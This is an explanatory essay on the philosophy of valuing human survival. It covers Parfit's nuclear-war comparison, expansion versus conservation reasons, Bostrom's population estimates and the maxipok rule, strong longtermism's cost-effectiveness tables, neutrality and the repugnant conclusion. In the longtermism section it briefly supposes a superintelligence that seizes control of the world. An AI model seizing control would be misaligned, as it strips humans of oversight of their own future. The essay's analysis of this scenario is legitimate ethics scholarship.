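# Why human survival matters: arguments from expansion and arguments from conservation

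## The question and the two kinds of answer

Human extinction is the end of humanity with no descendants. Many people think it would be a catastrophe and that we ought to work to prevent it, but they agree much less on why (Mogensen 2023, *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*). One common answer appeals to the enormous number of good future lives that people could live, on Earth and perhaps far beyond it. Another appeals to the worth of humanity as it already exists, with its cultures and projects. Both are reasons to deflect an asteroid on course for Earth, but they have different implications for other questions, such as how to weigh extinction against smaller disasters, or whether it would matter if machines took humanity's place.

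An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other event that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be one, even if it killed nobody.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*, where the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war was much greater.

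A count of deaths favours the majority. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and going on to 100% kills 80 million more. So if Parfit is right, something other than the deaths has to carry the weight, and his candidate was time. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of that possible history were a day, he wrote, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion come to about 0.4 seconds.)

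Parfit's verdict holds only if the 80 million survivors of the 99% war, or their descendants, would rebuild and last. If they would dwindle and die out within a century, both wars would have nearly the same outcome, and most of the loss would lie between peace and the 99% war.

Parfit named two groups who would share his verdict for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness in them, would point to all the happiness that would never exist. Others see little value in a sum of happiness and care about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community. For them, the loss would be the highest achievements of these kinds, which lie in future centuries.

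### Extinction without early deaths

The 100% war combines two losses, since everyone alive dies early and nobody comes after them. Mogensen points out that even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference is that other people will outlive them. Imagining extinction without the early deaths helps show how much that difference matters.

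Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, imagined one such case, in which a drug makes the life of everyone now alive as good as it can be but also makes them all infertile. If everyone takes it, the present generation lives happily and is the last. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, assigns numbers to the case. Without the drug, each existing person has a well-being of 8, and a great many later people live at 10. With the drug, each existing person rises to 10 and the later people never exist, so nobody who ever lives is worse off for it.

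Jeff McMahan, whose account of extinction Roberts examines, thinks that taking the drug would still make things worse. Since taking it is better for every existing person, he concludes that the explanation must refer to the people who could have had good lives but will never exist. But the end of humanity could also explain it, since a person might mind that without believing that the unborn have lost anything. For those who share McMahan's reaction, Glover's case shows that extinction is bad for some reason besides early death, but not which reason.

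Roberts herself does not share the reaction. She is among those who think that extinction, other things equal, makes the world neither better nor worse, because what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or will exist. On her view, the drug does not make the outcome worse.

Parfit (2017) returned to the question in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, an essay he submitted to a journal the day before he died. He imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Some pessimists would say this outcome is not bad, because they think most lives contain too much suffering to be worth inflicting on anyone. Parfit was more interested in optimists who also say it is not bad. They think most lives are worth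 living, but they hold that an outcome cannot be worse unless it is worse for somebody. A world with no more people is worse for nobody, so on their principle nothing bad has happened.

Parfit thought the principle was deeply mistaken, though not obviously so, and argued against it with a smaller case. Clare can conceive a child now who will have a disease and die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people believe she ought to wait. Yet if she does not wait, the child who dies at forty has no grounds for complaint, since that child's life is worth living and the alternative was never to exist. So one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone.

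That defeats the optimists' principle, but it does not settle the case of the thousand-year lives, because Clare has one child either way. Someone can agree that if children are going to exist, it is better that they be the ones with longer lives, and still doubt that it is better for more children to exist. Parfit acknowledged that whether more is better is the harder question.

### More good lives, or something worth keeping

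An expansion-based reason to prevent extinction rests on the number of good lives the future could hold if humanity lasts longer, spreads to more places, or both. The American political philosopher Gregory Kavka gave a clear early statement of one in his 1978 essay “The Futurity Problem”, excerpted on the university teaching site God and the Good Life. He imagined everyone now alive freely agreeing to be sterilised so that they could consume and pollute without worrying about their successors. The agreement would be unfair to nobody, because no later generation would exist to be wronged. The question is whether a moral person would still have any reason to object.

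Kavka thought that the reasons for preserving existing people's lives also support creating future ones. He suggested that, leaving religion aside, people will explain why existing lives are worth preserving by mentioning pleasure, experiences and relationships such as loving someone, or the human capacity to set and achieve goals. Whichever answer is right, future lives would almost certainly have the same feature. They would therefore be valuable too, which seems to be a reason to bring them about. This last inference is the weak point, because a reason to preserve a valuable life once somebody has it may not be a reason to start one.

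The total view is the theory that most directly supports the inference. It holds that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so adding a happy life improves it. Because the future is uncertain, people who reason this way usually use expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. A one-in-ten chance of a trillion good lives then counts as much as a certain hundred billion. Given the future population sizes that writers such as Nick Bostrom have estimated, even small changes in the probability of survival are hugely important by this reasoning.

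Two widely held beliefs challenge arguments from expansion. The intuition of neutrality holds that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. The procreation asymmetry holds that we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy people for their own sake. Parfit illustrated the asymmetry with two possible children. It would clearly be wrong to conceive a child knowing that it would live a few years in unrelievable pain, yet many people see no moral reason to conceive a child who would be happy.

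In the abstract of a paper that Queen's University announced, the philosopher Owen Clifton calls the appeal to total happiness the dominant view of why extinction matters, and objects that a dystopia might contain more net happiness than a utopia. If it did, this view would count losing the dystopia as worse, even though it seems to matter terribly if humanity loses a utopian future and much less if it loses a dystopian one.

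A conservation-based reason, by contrast, is a reason to preserve something valuable that already exists, such as humanity, its cultures or its projects. Arguments for such reasons usually start from final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. Somebody who values an ancient forest in this way has a reason to protect it, but no corresponding reason to plant another like it elsewhere. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts this answer with the appeal to more happy lives, and holds that trying to sustain humanity is the fitting response to its final value. Fanciullo reports that, on Frick's view, the case for sustaining humanity may fail if future lives would be very bad.

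### One planet or two

To separate the two kinds of reason, suppose that humanity could live on either one planet or two at the same time, with equally good lives on both. Suppose too that settling the second planet would do nothing to protect humanity from dying out. If it did, anyone who wants humanity to survive would have a reason to settle it.

Suppose each planet holds ten billion people at a time, and each person lives for a hundred years. Over a thousand years, one planet holds a hundred billion lives. Settling a second planet for the same thousand years would add another hundred billion, and so would a second thousand years on the first planet. If later generations matter because they add good lives, the two additions are equally good, and leaving the second planet empty is as great a loss as letting humanity end a thousand years sooner. If instead what matters is that humanity continues,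 only the extra thousand years count.

Many people who try this on themselves will find that the empty planet hardly troubles them but the early end does. That is some evidence, though not decisive, that their concern for survival was never mainly about how many people live. A defender of the total view can accept that the empty planet is a tragedy and reply that people are bad at feeling the size of large numbers, so humanity's end moves them when a hundred billion missing lives do not.

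The conservation side also faces an awkward case. Humanity might shrink over some centuries, by free choice and with nobody dying early, to a stable population of fifty thousand who keep the libraries, languages and laboratories in good order. Humanity would survive, but anyone who thinks a great deal would still be lost, compared with a world of ten billion flourishing people, probably gives some weight to numbers as well, and a person can consistently hold both kinds of reason.

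Parfit's admirers of ideal goods fit neither kind neatly. They look forward to achievements that do not exist yet, which require time for each century to build on the last. They are therefore not simply conserving, but they are not counting lives either. Kavka similarly compared the species to a person choosing between a few years of fast living and a long life of growing accomplishment. He argued that we have more respect for the person who chooses the long life, and should prefer the same for mankind. Mogensen lists Kavka among those who appeal to more flourishing lives, but Kavka also wanted the species' existing artistic, intellectual and scientific work to go on, which is close to a conservation-based reason.

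### The people alive now

A third reason to prevent extinction needs no theory about future people. Most ways for humanity to end would kill everyone alive, and those people have an interest in living. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) attribute to Elizabeth Finneron-Burns the view that extinction is wrong because it would be bad for some people who already exist, for instance by causing their premature deaths. This fits a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter because of how they affect particular people, here those who already exist. Believers in expansion or conservation can accept this reason without weakening their own case.

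The deaths of people alive now are a strong reason to prevent extinction, since eight billion early deaths alone would be the worst event in human history. But they are only part of the loss Parfit had in mind. If only those deaths counted, the 99% war would do 99% of the harm of the 100% war, which agrees with the majority's view and contradicts Parfit's. And in Glover's case, the interests of people alive now favour taking the drug.

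A dissenter might say that the rest of the supposed loss is an illusion, because humanity will inevitably die out sooner or later. Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that it does not matter precisely when humanity disappears. Defenders of expansion can reply that a later end means more good lives, and defenders of conservation that a thing worth keeping is worth keeping for longer. Mogensen discusses a related puzzle about what to compare extinction with. If some cause wipes out humanity this year, perhaps the nearest alternative is a world where the same cause does it slightly later, so that almost nothing is lost by extinction at any particular moment. The same reasoning would imply that little is lost in some ordinary deaths. Suppose a young woman is hit by a bus and dies. Had the crash not killed her that day, she might have died of her injuries within weeks, yet nobody concludes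 that she lost only those weeks. It seems more sensible to compare her death with the life she would have had without the crash, and extinction with the future humanity would have had without the catastrophe.

### Whose survival

All of this assumes that we can tell when humanity has ended, which may be hard in the far future. Mogensen imagines a time when no human organisms remain but billions of digital minds do. A digital mind runs on computer hardware and may be copied from a human brain or built as an AI system. The ones in his example descend from brain scans and have a psychology much like ours, so many people would hesitate to call this extinction. Someone who wants to prevent extinction in order to keep something of value that exists now would naturally ask how closely these later beings resemble us. If the reason is instead the number of good lives, resemblance matters only to the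 extent that it affects whether their lives are good.

The difficulty hardly arises for an extinction in the next few years, because the end of *Homo sapiens* would almost certainly also be the end of humanity. That could change quickly if superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task) arrived and could build great numbers of digital minds or take over running the world.

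## The expansion argument and its arithmetic

Frick's name for the basic expansion-based argument is the Argument from Additional Lives. Spelled out premise by premise, it runs like this:

1. If humanity avoids extinction, a very large number of people will live in the future. (Empirical.)
2. Most of them will have good lives. (Empirical, once we have a standard for what makes a life good.)
3. An additional good life makes an outcome better. (Ethical.)
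4. We have a reason to bring about better outcomes, and the bigger the improvement, the stronger the reason. (Ethical.)
5. Therefore we have a very strong reason to prevent human extinction.

Someone who denies that an additional good life makes an outcome better can accept any estimate of the future population and still reject the expansion argument. Even granting that premise, the argument needs two more ethical assumptions to support a conclusion as strong as the one it draws. The value of lives must add up, so that the trillionth good life counts for as much as the first, and a life must count the same whatever century it falls in. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley base their case on the second assumption and on the empirical claim that an astronomical number of people could exist.

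In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) thinks both assumptions can be loosened somewhat. Even if part of a world's value comes from its diversity, and each extra billion people adds less diversity, the loss from a small future is still enormous if some other significant part of the value keeps adding up. He thinks the conclusion also holds with a modest discount on future goods.

### Counting the stars

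In that paper, Bostrom set out to estimate how many lives humanity forgoes while it has not settled the stars around it. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and estimated that it contains roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars.

He then asked how many minds each star could support if they ran on computers. He used an estimate from the futurist Robert Bradbury that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star's energy could perform 10⁴² operations a second, given very advanced nanotechnology. All the stars together would then supply 10⁵⁵ operations a second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, and Bostrom thought that simulating convincing surroundings for each mind would not add much. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ minds at any one time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about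 three billion seconds, so that is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives for each second of delay, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer, he repeated the calculation with biological humans. If ten billion (10¹⁰) people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

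Nobody has built anything like Bradbury's computer, and his figure comes from an unpublished manuscript. Bostrom says that the exact numbers do not matter for his purposes, only that they are huge. The main conclusion of his paper does not depend on the size of the population at all.

### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, because a utilitarian also has to consider the chance that settlement never happens. He holds this even though, if a second's delay means ten trillion fewer lives, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than any ordinary charity could.

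Suppose that a fully settled supercluster would produce the same number of good lives, N, every year until its resources run out T years from now, and that the probability of humanity getting that far is p. The expected number of lives is then p × N × T. A delay of D years removes the first D years and leaves p × N × (T − D). Now suppose the delay also makes us safer, and raises p by one percentage point. The exchange is worth making as long as

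(p + 0.01) × N × (T − D) > p × N × T,

which holds whenever D is less than 0.01 × T ÷ (p + 0.01). Since p + 0.01 cannot be more than 1, the break-even delay is always at least one hundredth of T. Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is only one billion, one percentage point of safety is worth at least 10 million years of delay, and if the chance of success starts at 50%, it is worth nearly 20 million. Bostrom's own figure is “over 10 million years”.

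N appears on both sides and cancels, so the delay worth accepting for a given reduction in risk is the same whether the supercluster would hold 10³⁸ simulated minds or 10²³ biological ones. The calculation assumes that the future is very long, that each year of it is worth about as much as any other, and that the delay does not itself create danger, for example by leaving humanity exposed for longer to an unrelated threat. If the delay does create danger, that extra risk has to be subtracted from the gain in safety.

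Delays that humanity could realistically cause last years or decades. If T is a billion years and success is already likely, postponing settlement by one year is worthwhile when it lowers existential risk by slightly more than one in a billion. Bostrom therefore tells standard utilitarians to put safety before speed whenever the two conflict, and thinks they can replace the rule of maximising expected utility with the simpler rule of minimising existential risk. He finds the balance between safety and speed much closer for utilitarians who care only about people already alive.

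The universe is expanding, so galaxies pass permanently out of reach during each year of delay. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that we lose only about one part in five billion of what we could reach each year. At that rate, losing one percent would take some 50 million years, so this kind of loss does not strengthen the case for haste.

### Lower bounds and the maxipok rule

Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom estimated the size of the whole future instead of a rate of loss. He gave three estimates and intended all of them as lower bounds.

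Bostrom's smallest estimate leaves out both space travel and computer minds. Like Parfit, he assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. He also assumes that at least a billion people can live on it sustainably. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.

He estimates a total of 10³⁴ years of human life if humanity spreads through the accessible universe in biological form. He assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. That averages 10¹⁵ years of life per star, so the total implies about 10¹⁹ stars.

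His largest figure is for minds running on computers. A star that powers 10⁴² operations a second can support 10²⁵ minds at 10¹⁷ operations a second each, and he assumes the average star lasts five billion years. Across 10¹⁹ stars, that gives 5 × 10⁵³ years of experience, which he rounds to 10⁵⁴, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

Even the Earth-only figure of 10¹⁶ lives makes tiny reductions in risk look valuable. Lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, would save an expected hundred million lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. His proposed rule of thumb for such cases, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an “OK outcome”, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

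Maxipok differs from maximin, the better-known principle that we should choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Since some risk of extinction always remains, the worst possible result of every action includes imminent extinction, so maximin would have us choose whatever is best assuming we are about to go extinct. Bostrom remarks that, by that rule, we should all start partying. Maxipok takes the probability of extinction into account, so it gives us a reason to reduce that probability even though we cannot bring it to zero.

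Bostrom does not claim that the rule is always valid. He accepts that there are other moral ends, and he notes that very small chances and infinite values raise unsolved problems for theories that add up value. The rule also does not distinguish a barely acceptable future from a superb one, since both are OK. That would matter little if nearly every future were either close to the best possible or close to worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, rejects that assumption, partly because different groups might divide up the future's resources and use them in very different ways. If the essay is right, improving a future that avoids catastrophe can also matter a great deal.

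### How much of the universe is within reach

The accelerating expansion of space limits how far humanity can spread. Beyond a certain distance, nothing sent from Earth today would ever arrive, even at the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) distinguishes the affectable universe, the part we can still influence, from the observable universe, the part we can see.

The affectable part of the universe is much smaller than the observable part. In *A Map of the Universe* (2005), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott and his colleagues estimate that the observable universe contains about 6 × 10²² stars, but that our radio signals will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ of them (roughly 3%). That is still about 200 million times as many stars as Bostrom counted in the Virgo Supercluster.

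Spacecraft would reach fewer stars than radio signals, because they travel more slowly. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, excerpted as *How big is the cosmic endowment*, Bostrom says spacecraft could reach even 99% of the speed of light using a small fraction of the Solar System's resources. Other civilizations might also reach those stars first. Bostrom gives this as one reason for limiting his 2003 estimate to the supercluster, because the larger the region, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled it before we arrive.

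Distant galaxies matter less to practical choices than these totals suggest. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) compares spending a million dollars on reducing existential risk with giving the money to people in extreme poverty. In one of his models, settlement spreads outwards from Earth at a constant speed. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so over long distances, doubling the time spent expanding gives a civilization about eight times as much space. But Tarsney assumes a fixed chance each year of some event that cancels the benefit of having survived, such as a later catastrophe. The chance of escaping every such event shrinks exponentially, which eventually outweighs the cubic growth. He finds that the comparison with cash transfers depends almost entirely on the first tens to hundreds of millions of years of settlement, when humanity is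 still inside the supercluster.

### What leaving Earth and digital minds add

In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates the number of future lives in four regions, for biological people and for digital minds.

| Where humanity lives | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
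| Affectable universe | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

His biological figure for Earth assumes eleven billion people for a million years, roughly as long as other mammal species have lasted. It is a hundred times smaller than Bostrom's Earth-only figure because Bostrom assumes humanity lasts as long as the planet stays habitable.

Moving into the Solar System multiplies the biological total by 10¹³, and most of that increase comes from energy. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so Newberry multiplies the Earth's population by two billion and assumes that people live in artificial habitats in space. He also assumes a longer future, averaging 2.5 billion years. For digital minds, he sets aside 1% of the available power and allows each mind 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

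In the table, digital minds add a factor of a billion in the galaxy but only a thousand in the Solar System, mostly because of an arithmetical slip. Newberry says he multiplied the Solar System's biological population, about 2 × 10¹⁹, by the number of stars, about 10¹¹, to get the galaxy's. The product is 2 × 10³⁰, but he writes 10²⁵. Correcting this raises the biological totals to about 10⁴¹ for the Milky Way and 10⁵⁰ for the affectable universe, and digital minds then add a factor of roughly ten thousand at every scale.

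Bostrom's figures imply that digital minds add far more, a factor of 10¹⁵ in 2003 and 10²⁰ in 2013. The two writers nearly agree about how many digital minds a star could support, with 10²⁵ for Bostrom and 10²³ for Newberry, but they differ over biological people. Bostrom's 2013 assumptions give an average of only a million per star, because he has them living on habitable planets, which are rare. Newberry has them living in space habitats, which hold 10¹⁹ per star. How much digital minds add therefore depends largely on whether biological people could live in great numbers away from planets.

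On either set of figures, a future spent entirely on Earth would contain only a tiny fraction of the lives considered possible in the Argument from Additional Lives. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives on Earth are one part in 10¹⁶ of his biological total for the accessible universe. By this measure, if humanity lived happily on Earth for a billion years and then died out, it would have lost almost as much as if it died out tomorrow. Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars, by contrast, depends only on the billion years on Earth.

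Settlement carries great weight in the argument even if it is unlikely. Newberry points out that someone who gives large-scale settlement of the Solar System a one-in-a-million chance should still expect 10²¹ future lives from that possibility alone, ten million times Newberry's estimate for life on Earth. When estimates differ by so many powers of ten, the largest one that a person does not rule out determines nearly all of the expected value. Some critics, including Thorstad in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, think such reasoning inflates the value of reducing risk.

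### From the size of the future to priorities

Knowing that the future is huge isn't enough to decide what to do, since we might be unable to affect it. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, therefore add a premise about what money can achieve. They argue that in the most important decisions we face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (starting about a hundred years from now), and does much more good there than in the near future.

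To support this, they compare the best we can do for each period. For the near future, they use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, they look for a change that will not fade. Extinction is permanent, so lowering the chance of it this century affects everything afterwards. They multiply the reduction in risk that $100 buys by the expected number of future lives, assuming for simplicity that value is total well-being.

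Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. Because they do not want the case to rest on remote possibilities, they also try 10¹⁸, based on a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, and 10¹⁴, which assumes no space settlement and no digital minds. The table gives the value of $100 of spending in lives saved.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
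| NASA's survey of large asteroids, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligence safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the two larger estimates, every row does better than the bednets. On the smallest, only the work on superintelligence still does much better. The past asteroid survey does twice as well as the bednets, but nobody can fund it again. Preparing for pandemics falls slightly short of the bednets, and further asteroid detection does far worse.

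The superintelligence row has the weakest evidence, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the century, well below the 1–10% that experts tended to give, and suppose that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The row also differs in kind from the others because, as they observe, a superintelligence that seized control might go on to fill the stars with AI workers, leaving the future as populous as ever. In that scenario, safety work mainly protects how good future lives are, while the Argument from Additional Lives is about how many there will be.

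The case for pandemic work does not depend on anyone leaving Earth, however. The figure of 10¹⁴ follows from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the Earth's remaining billion years at ten billion lives a century, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper. If that chance is 10%, the expected number of lives is 10¹⁶, Bostrom's Earth-only figure. Preparing for pandemics would then save an expected two lives per $100, eighty times as many as the bednets. Further asteroid detection would save 0.003, still fewer than the bednets.

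All of these comparisons multiply very small probabilities by very large numbers. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, NASA's $71 million survey lowered the risk of extinction by about one in three billion. They acknowledge that their argument may depend on giving such small probabilities their full weight, although they think it survives changes to most of their other assumptions. Tarsney finds the case for prioritising the far future robust for somebody willing to act on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs, but he also finds that it depends heavily on those chances on some plausible views about the world.

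## Does adding happy people make the world better?

The expansion argument depends on the claim that an additional good life makes an outcome better. Kavka supported this claim by arguing that future lives will have whatever makes present lives worth preserving. The philosopher William MacAskill instead starts from the judgment, which almost everyone shares, that it would be bad to create somebody whose life consists only of agony. He thinks any argument for that judgment would also be a good argument that creating a flourishing life is good, so he concludes that it is. People who accept the procreation asymmetry share the judgment about agony but reject MacAskill's conclusion, so they need to explain why suffering can make it bad to create a life if happiness can't make it good.

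Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, agrees with MacAskill that we must accept both judgments or neither, but he rejects both. Creating a happy being does not make that being better off than it would have been otherwise, so he thinks it does no good in itself. By the same reasoning, creating a miserable being does no harm in itself. Bramble accepts this, and says we recoil from anyone who would knowingly create such a being because only a dreadful person would do it. But suppose chance alone produces a being on a distant planet who suffers terribly its whole life and whom nobody could help. Most people would think this made the universe worse, even though nobody's character is involved.

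Bramble also gives two examples that do not depend on his claims about misery. In the first, you have a wand that can create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe too remote for anyone ever to contact them. He thinks you do nothing bad if you put it down unused and get on with your life. In the second, humanity has achieved everything it could in science, art and morality, and its contented members unanimously decide to have no children. Bramble sees nothing to regret when they die out, although trillions of happy lives will never happen. He concludes that when extinction troubles us, apart from the harm to the last generation, it is because it would cut humanity's story short, which he considers deeply sad but not bad. Our poor grasp of large numbers may explain why we care too little about a trillion lives, but it explains less convincingly why many people do not care about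 them at all.

### What “neutral” could mean

In practice, we usually treat new lives as neutral. *Should We Value Population?* (Broome, 2005) gives the example of road safety. Many people saved by safer roads go on to have children, and the combined well-being of all their descendants is generally much greater than their own. Yet economists leave the descendants out when they put a value on road safety. A shortage of natural resources cannot explain this, because existing people use resources too, and we work hard to keep them alive.

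Broome shares the intuition, and quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's summary of it: “We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people”. He doesn't think it applies to every life. Adding a life full of suffering is bad, and some people believe that adding an extremely good life is good. The intuition is that between these is a wide neutral range, where adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse.

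It is natural to assume that “neither better nor worse” means “equally good”, but that reading fails. Frick shows why with three populations, in which each number is one person's lifetime well-being and “none” means that the person never exists:

R = (5, 3, 5, none)

S = (5, 3, 5, 3)

T = (5, 3, 5, 5)

Suppose that 3 and 5 are both in the neutral range. If adding the fourth person at either level leaves the world equally good, then S and T are each exactly as good as R, and therefore exactly as good as each other. But T is clearly better than S, because the same four people exist in both, the fourth is better off in T, and nobody is worse off. So on this reading, at most one level of well-being could be neutral.

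Defenders of neutrality can instead say that R and S are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone might similarly think that a great novelist and a great mathematician are not equal in achievement, but that neither is ahead. Slightly better books would not put the novelist ahead, although they would if the two were exactly equal. In the same way, R can be incommensurate with both S and T even though T is better than S.

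### Greedy neutrality

Broome has another objection, which applies even if "neutral" means incommensurate. Mogensen illustrates it with two people's well-being in three outcomes: (5, none), (5, 1) and (4, 4). The third outcome is better than the second, since the same people exist and well-being is higher in total and equally shared. By neutrality, the second is not worse than the first. If the third were worse than the first, the second would be too, since it is worse than the third. So the third cannot be worse than the first.

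Yet when we move from (5, none) to (4, 4), an existing person loses one unit of well-being, which is bad, and a new person comes to exist, which is supposed to be neutral. We would expect the two changes together to be bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because adding a neutral life can cancel a loss.

Frick calls the expectation that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is bad the decomposition principle, and argues that we should give it up. His example uses four people:

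A = (3, 2, 5, none)

C = (3, 2, 4, 4)

D = (3, 4, 4, 2)

In C, the third person is one unit worse off than in A, and a fourth person exists at 4. The decomposition principle implies that C is worse than A. But C and D contain the same levels of well-being (one 2, one 3 and two 4s), so if it does not matter who has which life, they are equally good. D does not seem worse than A, because the second person's gain of two units outweighs the third person's loss of one, and the added life is neutral. Since C is as good as D, C is not worse than A either. If this is right, a neutral life can affect how two outcomes compare, so we cannot leave it out.

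Giving up the principle also lets people accept the procreation asymmetry without concluding that extinction would be better. The philosopher Nils Holtug has argued for that conclusion on the grounds that some future people will be miserable if humanity continues, and the asymmetry gives no weight to the happiness of the rest. But his argument assumes that adding miserable lives, which is bad, along with happy lives, which is neutral, must be bad overall. Mogensen compares (5, none, none) with (5, 1, 1) and (5, −1, 5). The second outcome is not worse than the first, because adding happy lives is neutral. The third is plausibly better than the second, because one person gains four units and another loses only two. So the third is not worse than the first, even though it contains a life not worth living. People who accept the asymmetry therefore need not welcome extinction, though they still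 cannot give the expansion argument as a reason to prevent it.

The problem with Frick's reply is that neutral lives can cancel good things as well as bad ones. Mogensen shows this with the outcomes (5, none), (6, 1) and (5, 5), where the first entry is an existing person's well-being and the second is that of a person who might be added. The third outcome is better than the second, but by neutrality it is not better than the first. The second therefore cannot be better than the first either, even though it only gives the existing person one more unit of well-being and adds a neutral life.

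This matters because many policies affect the size of the population. Broome expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people and to change how many people ever live, though he does not predict whether there will be more or fewer. If those changes are neutral in the greedy sense, we may be unable to say that global warming makes the world worse. Harvard University's report of a talk he gave, *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, describes the same threat to judgments about environmental and social policies in general. Humanity's survival would add so many lives that they might also cancel the other good things about survival, including those that conservation-based reasons appeal to.

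Broome concludes that we should abandon neutrality as a claim about goodness, even though he finds it very attractive. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that neutrality can be defended if we interpret it correctly. Frick has since changed his position. In a 2022 paper that Mogensen discusses, he says that (4, 4) is worse than (5, none) and that how outcomes compare can depend on which options are available. On this view, (5, 1) is worse than (5, none) when (4, 4) is available, because choosing (5, 1) would then be unjust to the second person. There is no such injustice when (4, 4) is unavailable. Mogensen objects that the three outcomes could also arise without anyone choosing between them, and the original problem would then return.

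### The repugnant conclusion

The total view avoids these problems by counting every happy life as an improvement. But it also implies that for any population of people with very good lives, some larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of one trillion. The total view ranks this world below one with 101 trillion people who have a well-being of 0.01 each, because their total is 1.01 trillion.

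The same arithmetic applies to humanity's future. Mogensen discusses the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by copies of scanned human brains. Hanson expects most of the work to be done by “spurs”, copies that exist for only minutes or hours to complete a single task. On the total view, if each spur's brief life were even slightly worth living, a future with enough of them would be better than a smaller civilization of people with long and happy lives.

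*Population ethics and conflict-of-value imprecision* points out that the problem arises for any moral theory on which well-being matters when other things are equal, so rejecting the total view does not avoid it.

Some philosophers keep the total view but change how they measure well-being. One version, which Mogensen calls lexical total utilitarianism, gives each life a score for higher goods, such as creativity and understanding, and another for lower pleasures. It ranks populations by their total of higher goods and uses lower pleasures only to break ties, so no number of lives containing only mild pleasures can outweigh a population rich in higher goods. Adding lives with higher goods still makes the world better, so the expansion argument still applies. But in its simplest form, this version implies that a single life with some higher goods can make up for any number of lives that contain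 only suffering of the lower kind.

### How much better is a much larger future?

Other views avoid the repugnant conclusion by combining people's well-being differently. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each life's well-being before adding them up. Adding a life that is worth living but below that level therefore makes the world worse. The average view ranks outcomes by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. Variable-value views multiply that average by a number that rises with the size of the population but gradually levels off, so they resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

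To compare what these views imply about the future, suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average well-being of 10, and that everyone in the future would have a well-being of 30. The table shows how much better the world would be, compared with extinction now, if another trillion people lived, or another 10¹⁶ (Bostrom's Earth-only figure). For the variable-value view, the multiplier is N ÷ (N + 10¹²), where N is the number of people who ever live.

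| View | A trillion more lives | 10¹⁶ more lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Critical level of 20 | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |
| Critical level of 40 | −10¹³ | −10¹⁷ |
| Average | 18.2 | 20.0 |
| Variable-value | 13.9 | 29.1 |

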